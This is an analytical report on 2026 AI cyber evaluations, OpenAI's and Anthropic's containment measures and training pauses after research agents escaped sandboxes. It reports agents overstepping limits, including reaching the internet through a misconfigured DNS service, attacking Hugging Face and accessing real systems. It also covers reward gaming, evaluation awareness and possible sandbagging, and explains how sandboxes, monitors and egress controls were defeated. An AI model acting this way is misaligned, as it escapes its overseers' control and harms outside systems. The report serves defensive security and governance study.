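AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

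By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier count for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

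With ten attempts per model, such differences are uncertain. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The results on The Last Ones alone do not establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the older one, but the newer one's success on Cooling Tower makes that likely.

These ranges were also much easier than the targets in OpenAI's Critical criteria. The networks were small and weakly defended, the models started with access to them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results show that by spring two companies had models that could carry out a long attack unaided, but do not establish that either model was Critical.

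AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model, solved the range in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

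AISI had planted no route through this network and gave the models only the objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is the best outside evidence that Astra also comes close to the strategy criterion for Critical, although it came three months after OpenAI's finding.

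Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an error in the network's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Every run could benefit from the same error, so the perfect record of twelve successes is weak evidence of how the model would do from the intended starting point. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. However, Sol failed on the same range, so the set-up error did not make the task trivial.

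### What the scores leave out

Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". The lack of a security team weakens the case that Astra meets the strategy criterion, which concerns complete attacks. It matters much less for the zero-day criterion, because a working browser exploit is dangerous whether or not anyone was monitoring the model that wrote it. Having a security team also gives a developer little assurance about its own network, since OpenAI had one in July and agents still gained administrator control of a research cluster.

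A score can also be too low because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call weak elicitation. Sol's 5.5% is one example. Lee and Brumley also found that, in their standard set-up, GPT-5.5 could use one flaw to take partial control of a program, but it ran arbitrary code only when they used OpenAI's own command-line tool. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A determined thief could use more tokens than a test allows, so a developer should treat a low score as a minimum unless it has tried hard to raise it.

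Test results also go out of date quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI also observes that a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable. A developer that tests a model only once, early in training, may miss when the model crosses the threshold, so a development gate needs fresh tests as training continues.

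A model that recognises a test of its ability could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo was studying Astra's conduct rather than its hacking skill, but OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to. OpenAI did not report sandbagging in its hacking tests, and any sandbagging could only have made the results look weaker, so this concern does not undermine the finding that Astra reached Critical. If a successor to Astra scored unexpectedly low, its developer would have to show that the score reflected the model's full ability before relaxing any controls.

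## Defining the stronger security standard and testing whether it is met

Once OpenAI had decided to treat Astra as possibly Critical, its staff needed a way to tell which work could continue. OpenAI named the main controls in its posts of 7 and 18 August, most of them in a phrase or a single sentence. Some protect the weights from theft, while others restrict the model itself.

### The controls and whom they stop

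Most of the controls target the model itself, and the most basic is sandboxed execution. The simplest kind of sandbox, a container, limits what a program can see but shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine, so one flaw in that core can let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program inside it has to break through a much narrower layer of software to reach the host. In August OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by a model. It extended the rule to software that processes an agent's output and could be compromised by it. For example, a scoring program must read the model's answers, and a flaw in the program could let a carefully built answer run code outside the sandbox.

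An isolated test environment separates the whole test, including its targets and scoring, from the systems the company uses for other work. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox then finds little worth attacking. Isolation also mainly restrains the model. OpenAI requires its strictest controls for Astra, for specialised cyber models, and for all other cyber-related work, whichever model is involved. These controls would therefore apply to a repeat of the July test with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol is only at High.

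Restrictions on network and tool access work best when they block everything except a short list of approved connections and actions. They can hinder both a thief stealing the weights and an agent trying to reach a target, since both need a route, though in August OpenAI was mainly trying to restrain the model. OpenAI had listed egress controls, which limit outgoing traffic, among its basic defences in an earlier post on cyber resilience.

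OpenAI found in its investigation that agents could get around those defences in July by having the shared package service send internet requests on their behalf. The service also held a message board where the agents exchanged what they learned, which disappeared when the security team rebuilt the service. Removing such services mainly guards against the model, but it also leaves an intruder with fewer systems to move into.

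Standing privileges are permissions that an account holds all the time, whether it needs them or not. Granting a permission for one job and then letting it expire helps about equally against a thief who has taken over an employee's account and an agent that has found a password.

Weight protection is the control most clearly aimed at thieves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists encryption in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person, and detailed access logs. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so somebody who controls that server may be able to copy them from memory. Weight protection can also stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, but it does not restrict anything else the model does.

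Continuous security testing looks for failures in all the other controls. OpenAI is automating this testing by using its own models to run simulated attacks. An attack that starts inside a sandbox tests whether the model can be contained, while one that starts from an employee's stolen laptop tests defenses against a thief.

Much of this was already in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. For models at High, OpenAI required workload isolation, network segmentation (dividing a network into parts with barriers between them), limited privileges and regular red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The July agents got out despite these requirements. The August posts promised stronger versions of these controls and applied them to more of the research environment. This may be a large improvement, but the names of the controls are not enough to tell how large.

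### RAND's five levels of protection against theft

The best-known scale for securing models concerns theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies about 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each describing the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

| RAND level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
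|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

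Each level adds to the measures of the one below it. By level 3, a developer should keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and sharply reduce the number of people who can access them. RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that reach its cyber threshold, and levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Version 3.1 of the framework still recommends security for each capability level. Level 2 is a modest standard for a model that is good at hacking, since a criminal group with a million dollars could be expected to defeat it.

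Anthropic's security standards match RAND's levels less closely. With Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protections designed to keep out sophisticated non-state attackers. These are closest to RAND's level 3, but the match is inexact because Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers they were meant to stop. Its current policy calls for an argument that addresses particular kinds of attacker, and RAND's levels are also based on types of attacker. But the policy has no threshold for cyber capability, so an improvement in a model's hacking ability does not by itself oblige Anthropic to protect the model's weights more strongly.

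OpenAI's framework refers instead to general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company manages information security systematically, and a SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether the company's stated controls worked over a period. Neither specifies how strong an attacker the company can withstand, so they can't be used to place OpenAI on RAND's scale.

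### Why protection against theft does not contain a model

When an agent works on a task, its weights normally sit on one group of servers and the code it writes runs in sandboxes on another. The model sends commands to a sandbox as text, the sandbox runs them, and the results return as text. A developer that protects its weights concentrates on the first group, so it could make those servers almost impossible to breach and still leave the sandboxes poorly isolated.

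One of the protections that Anthropic introduced in 2025 limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit can make stealing the weights impractical, but it may hardly slow an agent sending out an attack program, because the program is much smaller. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, come to a million megabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to copy them out, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. An attack program of 100 kilobytes would get through the same connection in a tenth of a second.

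A network channel that would be nearly useless for stealing a large model can still let an agent get outside help, as an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 showed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), a research model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that a misconfigured DNS service, which translates web addresses into network addresses, was passing its requests to the internet, and it used this to question a public chatbot.

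Identity checks are also less useful against an agent than against a thief. Strong passwords and approved devices make it harder for a thief to get in, but an agent starts inside the developer's systems, on a job that an employee has authorised, with permission to run code. So the developer cannot tell a safe job from a dangerous one by checking who started it.

The two kinds of protection overlap. Limited privileges and a divided network hinder both thieves and agents, and a developer that met RAND's highest levels across its whole research network would probably also contain many agents. Containment also helps prevent theft, since the July agents obtained access to OpenAI's cloud secrets. A developer can hardly claim to have secured the weights of a model as good at hacking as Astra if it has not contained the model.

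But the 2025 framework required its list of security controls for every model at High, while it offered the measures against a misaligned model only as examples. A development gate needs to require both, because a company could otherwise pass every theft-related check and still run another test like the one in July.

### A checklist, a design rule and an attack

A developer can offer different kinds of proof that it meets a standard. It can show that it has completed a checklist, or that the system has a certain property by design. OpenAI, for example, requires that one compromised workload or supporting service alone not give access to the internet or other internal networks. The developer can also attack the system and see whether the defences hold.

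A hypothetical training cluster has 1,000 sandboxes in which agents practise writing software. A separate group of servers holds the model's weights. The sandboxes download code packages from an internal store, which fetches new ones from the internet, and a scoring program reads the agents' answers.

An inspection that checks each part of a system separately can miss what an agent could do by combining them. Suppose an inspector confirms that the weights are encrypted, staff log in with two forms of identification, every program is the latest released version, and no sandbox has a connection to the internet. An agent could still escape by taking control of the package store, which does have a connection.

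A checklist can also record what staff believe about a system rather than how it behaves. In a cyber evaluation at the security company Irregular, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the public internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and OpenAI reported that a model broke into the real website. The model did not need a sophisticated escape or a zero-day to do this. A checklist entry reading "no internet access" would not have revealed the mistake, but a program that tried to open an outside page every few minutes probably would have. On 7 August OpenAI said it would provide recommended security controls to outside testing partners, which makes sense because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when another organization tests it.

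To check the design rule, an engineer draws every component and every connection, assumes that an agent fully controls one component, and traces what the agent could reach from there. The scoring program passes because it has no outside connection. The package store fails because it connects to the internet. The engineer can repair the design by cutting that connection and having another machine download packages, inspect them and pass them inward. An agent would then have to compromise both the store and the download machine to reach the internet.

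This is much better evidence than the checklist, because it covers flaws that nobody has found yet. The engineer doesn't need to know how an agent might take over the store, only what would happen if it did. But the benefit depends on the two barriers failing for different reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both will fail in about 1% of years. If half of each barrier's risk comes from software they share, the chance that both fail rises to a little over 5%, because one flaw in that software can defeat both.

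The rule is also fairly weak for a Critical model. It covers only one compromise, but such a model may break through the store and then the download machine. To contain it, a developer needs more barriers, built from different software, and a good chance of detecting the model after it breaks through the first.

An attack tests the cluster as built, including mistakes that the engineer's drawing doesn't show. The developer puts capable agents in a copy of the cluster, tells them to reach an outside server and gives them plenty of time. One success proves that the cluster does not meet the standard, but a run of failures proves much less, for the same reason that failed hacking attempts cannot easily show that a model lacks an ability. Even after 300 independent failures, the true success rate could still be about 1%, which would mean around ten escapes if 1,000 agents tried to get out.

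OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests another way to use attacks, called canary evaluations. The developer builds simpler, weaker versions of its security controls and tests whether the model can break them. If it cannot, the real controls are probably safe from that model. Astra had the opposite result on Sandbox Bench, where it broke 10 of 22 components modelled on OpenAI's own. Given that score, a developer should not trust any single component of this kind to contain Astra.

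A sensible developer would use all of these together. The design rule should come first, because it determines how many things have to go wrong before an agent gets out. Attacks then show whether the cluster follows the design. The checklist is the weakest proof of security, but a computer can run it every hour and catch a setting that somebody has changed.

### What OpenAI's own agents found

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had red-teamed its research environments during a two-week pause in some training. The incident of 20 September showed that there was still a way out of them. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and used the time for a larger testing campaign, which it described on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

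The test was meant to find out whether agents could escape from the environments where OpenAI trains and tests its models. The company formed teams of agents from its models with the strongest hacking ability and set them to work on isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave them source code and configuration details, according to Diario TI. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing the security boundaries inside the network. An agent in ordinary training would usually start with less information, so the test was harder on the defences than most real attempts would be. This is a strength, because the July agents learned a great deal about OpenAI's systems by sharing their discoveries, and a developer should not rely on agents knowing little about its systems.

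The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune. They escaped even from hardened virtual machines, the stronger kind of sandbox. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, which was one of the central failures in July.

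One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. An attacker could send malicious data to a program that used Brotli and make it run the attacker's code. The mistake was corrected in Brotli's source code in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time, The Straits Times reported. A company that had installed every release would still have had the flaw, and would have passed a checklist that required only the latest version. Brotli is also part of Node.js and Bun, which run server programs, and of Envoy, which directs network traffic. A single flaw of this sort could therefore be present in several barriers at once, as the calculation for the imagined cluster assumed.

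OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and informed the maintainers of the affected software. Brotli has since released corrected versions. OpenAI also changed the DNS settings behind the September incident. It limited requests to approved domains and record types and added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI took some reassurance from the campaign as well. According to the same statement in The Tribune, none of the escape routes the agents found was both easy to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitors. This narrow claim does not rule out a route that takes real skill, which Astra has, or an easy route that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety depends on somebody stopping the agent in time.

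The campaign is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was testing seriously, because a company that wanted a comfortable result would not have given its best hacking models the source code. It is also evidence that the environments did not meet a demanding standard when the tests began, more than a month after OpenAI announced its stronger requirements. The repairs make the known routes safer, but the only way to learn more about how many others remain is to attack the repaired environments again, preferably with a newer model. OpenAI judged the improvements sufficient to resume training on 1 October.

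### Training without the live internet

OpenAI also now trains its frontier models, and runs most of their evaluations, without access to the live internet, a change that depends less on finding every flaw. Models still have to learn to search and browse, so the company built what it calls an offline world of web pages it had collected and indexed in advance. Inside it, agents can use browsers and other computer tools, run code, and communicate only with other authorised agents, according to Diario TI.

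This means OpenAI no longer has to decide repeatedly which web requests to allow. That decision is difficult when agents need the live web, because a skilled agent can look for a harmful request that resembles a permitted one. With an offline copy, almost any attempt to reach an outside website is suspicious, so monitoring is easier and the developer can block the attempt without interrupting legitimate work.

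The offline environment still has some connections to outside networks, which OpenAI needs to operate and monitor its experiments. OpenAI protects these connections with layers that include restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters and barriers between parts of the network. After the July incident, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos had told IT Brew that the right place for such a test was "completely air-gapped", meaning that it has no network connection to the internet.

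An air gap would be safer for a short test of hacking ability, where staff could carry the results out by hand. It would be much harder to use for a weeks-long training run on thousands of machines, since engineers have to watch the run and may need to stop it quickly. As a compromise, a developer could air-gap the most dangerous evaluations and allow a few guarded connections for training. OpenAI's arrangement is defensible for training, but every connection it keeps has to satisfy the design rule, including those used for monitoring.

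An agent in the offline world may still look for a way out if the stored pages do not contain an answer. In September the agent did so because its search tool could not help with the task. OpenAI can make this less likely by checking that a task can be solved with what is available. It could also have learned this from the ExploitGym tasks that may have had no solution.

A drawback of this restriction is that stored pages go out of date, and a model that has practised only on them may be worse at handling the live web, where sites change and other people respond. OpenAI has said it will keep the restriction until its safeguards have improved enough to justify wider access, but it did not specify what improvement would be enough.

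### What outsiders cannot yet check

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not include a full checklist of the stronger requirements or cite any outside certification that a research environment meets them. The company's ISO and SOC 2 work covers its general information security programme, which it says protects assets such as weights and customer data. An auditor could approve that programme without checking whether an agent can leave a sandbox.

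The August posts also give no figure for how many workloads then met the requirements, and no measurable definition of "stronger isolation". When OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, it said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but readers had no written list to check the run against.

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI assigned four outside groups to assess alignment, safeguards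 and monitoring. These assessments are valuable, but they do not certify the security of a training cluster.

OpenAI has good reason not to publish a complete list of its barriers and the software behind each one, because the list would help an attacker and a future model might read it in training. Without that risk, it could publish how many separate compromises an agent would need to reach the internet, how many red-team attempts it ran and for how long, how many succeeded before and after the repairs, and who outside the company confirmed the figures. The 2025 framework already promises regular checks by third-party auditors for models at High, with a public summary of the findings, so it would be odd to offer less for a model at Critical.

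## Choosing which activities to pause

When OpenAI raised its security standard in the summer of 2026, much of its research did not meet it, and the company had to decide which jobs to stop. After the attack on Hugging Face, it mainly stopped jobs that could run code or reach the internet, whichever model they used. In August, it stopped jobs because they used Astra, which it suspected had reached the Critical capability threshold; no such threshold had prompted the earlier decision.

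### What OpenAI stopped

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused inference with its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This stopped training as well as testing, because models use inference to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could restart.

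This was a sensible way to choose in an emergency. The July agents had needed code execution to break into the package service and internet access to reach Hugging Face, and an engineer can quickly check whether a job has either without having to judge how capable the model is. But a rule like this also stops harmless training, such as a model learning to edit slides in a sandbox.

OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did not publish the dates, but if the pause began with the shutdown on 20 July, it ended on about 3 August, before the company had announced anything about Astra. Release plans are an odd basis for pausing development because they don't affect what an agent can break into, but OpenAI had separate measures for its research models. It locked away the weights of the prototype behind most of the July attack, which it never meant to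 release, and its rule on code and internet access covered other research models.

On 7 August OpenAI began requiring that Astra run only in higher-security research environments, and it paused the Astra work that did not yet comply. It held back the largest planned RL run until 28 August. OpenAI had called this run "planned" in August and then said it had "restarted" it, so outsiders cannot tell whether training had begun before the hold. In September OpenAI indicated that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

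### What kept running

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI kept working on customer products and other research. It also continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, which it used to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards before committing to the largest run.

This helps to explain why OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. The largest run could not go ahead without more evidence of alignment, which had to come from experiments, so delaying those experiments would have delayed the run. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

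But "safety work" is a vague term, and a team that wants to restart early has a reason to apply it to its own project. The July hacking tests were safety work in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI ran them to decide what safeguards its models needed. OpenAI's priority rule put safety work earlier in the restart order but held it to the same security requirements. This is right, because an experiment meant to improve safety can go wrong as easily as any other.

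Researchers who could not use Astra also found other things to do. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI's allocation of GPUs (the processors that train and run models) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the RL workloads it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that other models had about 2.9 times Astra's allocation beforehand:

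0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9

For every 100 GPUs originally in these workloads, the number used for Astra-class models fell from about 25 to about 10 in a week. The number used for other models rose from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only 2 or 3.

This shift reduced work on Astra, the model OpenAI most feared, but did not make the overall research programme much smaller. Other models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The extra work on models other than Astra was acceptable only if the isolation and monitoring OpenAI had introduced since July were good enough for them.

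### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic began its own investigation after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company then paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for those models. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks with their tools and grader.

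| Developer | Work paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier inference in research clusters with code execution or internet-capable tools | About 20 July | Job by job |
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | After the July incident | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Astra work below the new security bar | 7 August | Job by job; many still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | No date given; on hold by 18 August | 28 August |
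| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After its July incidents | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After its July incidents | By 31 August, after a brief pause |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | After its July incidents | Most after several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI's August pause targeted a model, while Anthropic's RL pause targeted sets of tasks. A good argument for Anthropic's approach is that a badly designed task can teach a model to misbehave even in a perfect sandbox. Anthropic tested this by training one of its larger models on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then put the model through simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, in which another language model made up the result of every tool call.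 The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

Anthropic deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment does not show how much damage a few of them would do in a normal training run. It does suggest that a developer should consider what the model will learn from a job, as well as which systems the job can access.

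A pause can't remove a behavior the model has already learned. In February, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards during training, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and put them back only after repairs, but some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

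The two companies presented their decisions very differently. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its RL pause four days later, which made it look like the more cautious company. Anthropic's pauses became public only at the end of the month, in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), so people comparing the companies in mid-August did not know about them. Some of Anthropic's RL environments may well have been on hold on 14 August. That would be compatible with its statement, because stopping some environments is not the same as pausing a model.

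*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, describes Anthropic's evaluation pause as minor and its RL pause as the important one, though smaller than OpenAI's. This is plausible, but neither company has published enough about the computing power involved for others to check it.

### Sorting six jobs under the August rules

Suppose a laboratory adopts the rules OpenAI had published by 18 August, and six of its jobs are still in their old environments without the new monitoring. In the table below, "run" means a job may continue where it is, "migrate" means it stops until it has moved to a hardened environment, and "pause" means it stops with no clear way to restart under the published rules.

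| Job | With Astra | With GPT-5.6 Sol | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with code execution | Migrate and monitor | Migrate and monitor | How large a run may be before it needs separate approval |
| RL without tools | Migrate | Run, if the scoring program is isolated | Whether Astra needs monitoring here |
| Internal cyber evaluation | Migrate and monitor | Migrate and monitor | Whether it gets priority as safety work |
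| Outside tester's cyber evaluation | Pause | Pause | Whether the tester must adopt OpenAI's controls |
| Employee's coding agent | Migrate and monitor | Unclear | Whether it counts as a research workload |
| Text-only inference | Migrate | Run, unless the work is cyber-related | Whether Astra needs the full standard without tools |

RL with code execution is the easiest activity to classify. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any frontier research workload that runs model-written code, and monitoring for tool-using RL with models at least as capable as Sol. A small Astra run that met these conditions could go ahead in August, but the largest had to wait for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did not say how large a run had to be before this extra condition applied.

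In RL without tools, a model might answer mathematics questions and receive a score. The monitoring rules do not cover this model because it cannot run code, but the scoring program still needs isolation if an answer could compromise the program. If the model is Astra, the job has to move to an environment with OpenAI's strictest security anyway, because OpenAI required that for workloads involving Astra. These rules only address containment, so a laboratory could follow all of them and still teach the model to cheat if the questions reward cheating.

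The internal cyber evaluation gets the same answer for both models, since the strictest security applies to all cyber-related work.

It is harder to decide whether to pause an outside tester's evaluation, because the tester owns the environment. OpenAI paused "internal activities" and said it would give testing partners "recommended" controls, so a partner could read the rules as allowing its test to continue. The laboratory in the example should pause the test until someone settles whether the rules allow it. OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra might cover part of the risk, since it applies to all inference with tools, but OpenAI did not say whether this included inference for outsiders.

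Anthropic's rule is clearer, because a laboratory using it would know when to restart a test. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and it restarted outside cyber evaluations on that basis. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins, and should confirm that each task has a solution.

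Isolating an employee's coding agent takes away the access to company code and internal services that makes it useful. With Astra, OpenAI clearly required monitoring of such agents and applied the strictest security. With Sol, the new monitoring rule named only RL training and evaluations, although OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents before July. The isolation rule covered "frontier research workloads", which probably include an agent that writes training code for a new model but probably not one that fixes the billing system.

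The July pause did not cover text-only inference. OpenAI's August rule stated no exception for Astra jobs without tools, so, read literally, it made even a plain question to Astra wait for a secure environment. This makes some sense because the servers that answer the question hold the weights. A person can also copy an attack program from a text answer and run it by hand. If an employee asks Sol for such a program, the job becomes cyber-related and the strictest standard applies, even though the model has no tools.

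The rules work well for jobs inside a research cluster and less well where outsiders and ordinary employees use the model. A developer could fix much of this by listing common types of job in advance and stating whether each should be paused by default. Any job not on the list would stay paused until somebody other than its owner had classified it.

### Whether a selective pause kept OpenAI's promise

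OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical capability level until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company halted some of Astra's development and let the rest continue.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described OpenAI's steps as following the framework's rules for a model this capable, and Axios said the framework required the slowdown. The argument that OpenAI complied is that the halt ends once a standard exists, and on 7 August OpenAI was already comparing Astra jobs with a set of strengthened requirements. OpenAI also held back the largest run, which probably would have improved its models' capabilities more than any other job.

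One argument against pausing only some activities is that the pause should come before the new safeguards. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development so that the company has time to work out further safeguards. On this reading, if OpenAI had no Critical standard on 7 August, it should have stopped all further development of Astra that day. OpenAI had not called its new requirements a Critical standard.

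Astra-class models kept about 40% of their earlier GPU allocation the following week, all of it for RL. Some of this RL may have tested safeguards, as most of it had before 7 August, but OpenAI gave no breakdown for the later week. Either way, the halt clause has no exception for safety work.

Based on the wording, the case against OpenAI is stronger. A dated record showing that the company had approved a Critical standard by 7 August would largely rebut it, but OpenAI did not mention one in its August posts.

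OpenAI has the better case on the purpose of the rule, since a complete halt would also have stopped the tests that confirmed Astra was Critical. The July stop had also given OpenAI several weeks to examine workloads one at a time, so by 7 August some jobs already had a secure place to run. The framework should have allowed for such jobs in advance. Because it did not, OpenAI had to decide for itself which exceptions to make when every exception saved it money.

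### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total in money or working time. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and estimated that monitoring required roughly 20% more compute on top of the inference being monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably took $4 million to $15 million of computing power, which is a cost of the incident rather than of the pauses.

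According to the GPU figures, total RL training fell sharply after the July shutdown while teams rebuilt their workflows, so OpenAI lost a good deal of training time. In August the total hardly changed, because researchers moved to other models. The Astra restrictions therefore mainly delayed Astra and its successors. The largest run was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, and for up to 39 days if the hold began with the July shutdown.

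Anthropic gave no figure for its summer pauses either, but it did describe the work it set aside for a security effort that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort still missed the weakness behind the July incidents, which was in the evaluations that outside partners ran.

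When OpenAI slowed down, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had fallen behind Anthropic in AI coding and annualised revenue, ThePrint reported. But Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than delaying for a fixed period.

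OpenAI concluded from the GPU figures that any debate about the pace of AI should also cover how developers use the computing power that new controls free up. A developer could pause work on a dangerous model and spend those weeks training another that soon becomes just as dangerous. The pause would then delay dangerous capabilities by less than its full length.

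## Making monitoring a condition of agentic work

The jobs that OpenAI allowed to continue in August still carried some risk, because even a hardened environment can have an undiscovered flaw. Its rules therefore required monitoring as well as isolation for much of the work in which a model uses tools. OpenAI had previously monitored the agents doing the work it considered most dangerous. When a developer makes monitoring a condition, an agent is not allowed to run unless something is checking what it does.

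### A model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI had already made monitoring a condition of using one model before the attack on Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved an Erdős conjecture. A limited group of employees could use it under monitoring. It often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had stopped.

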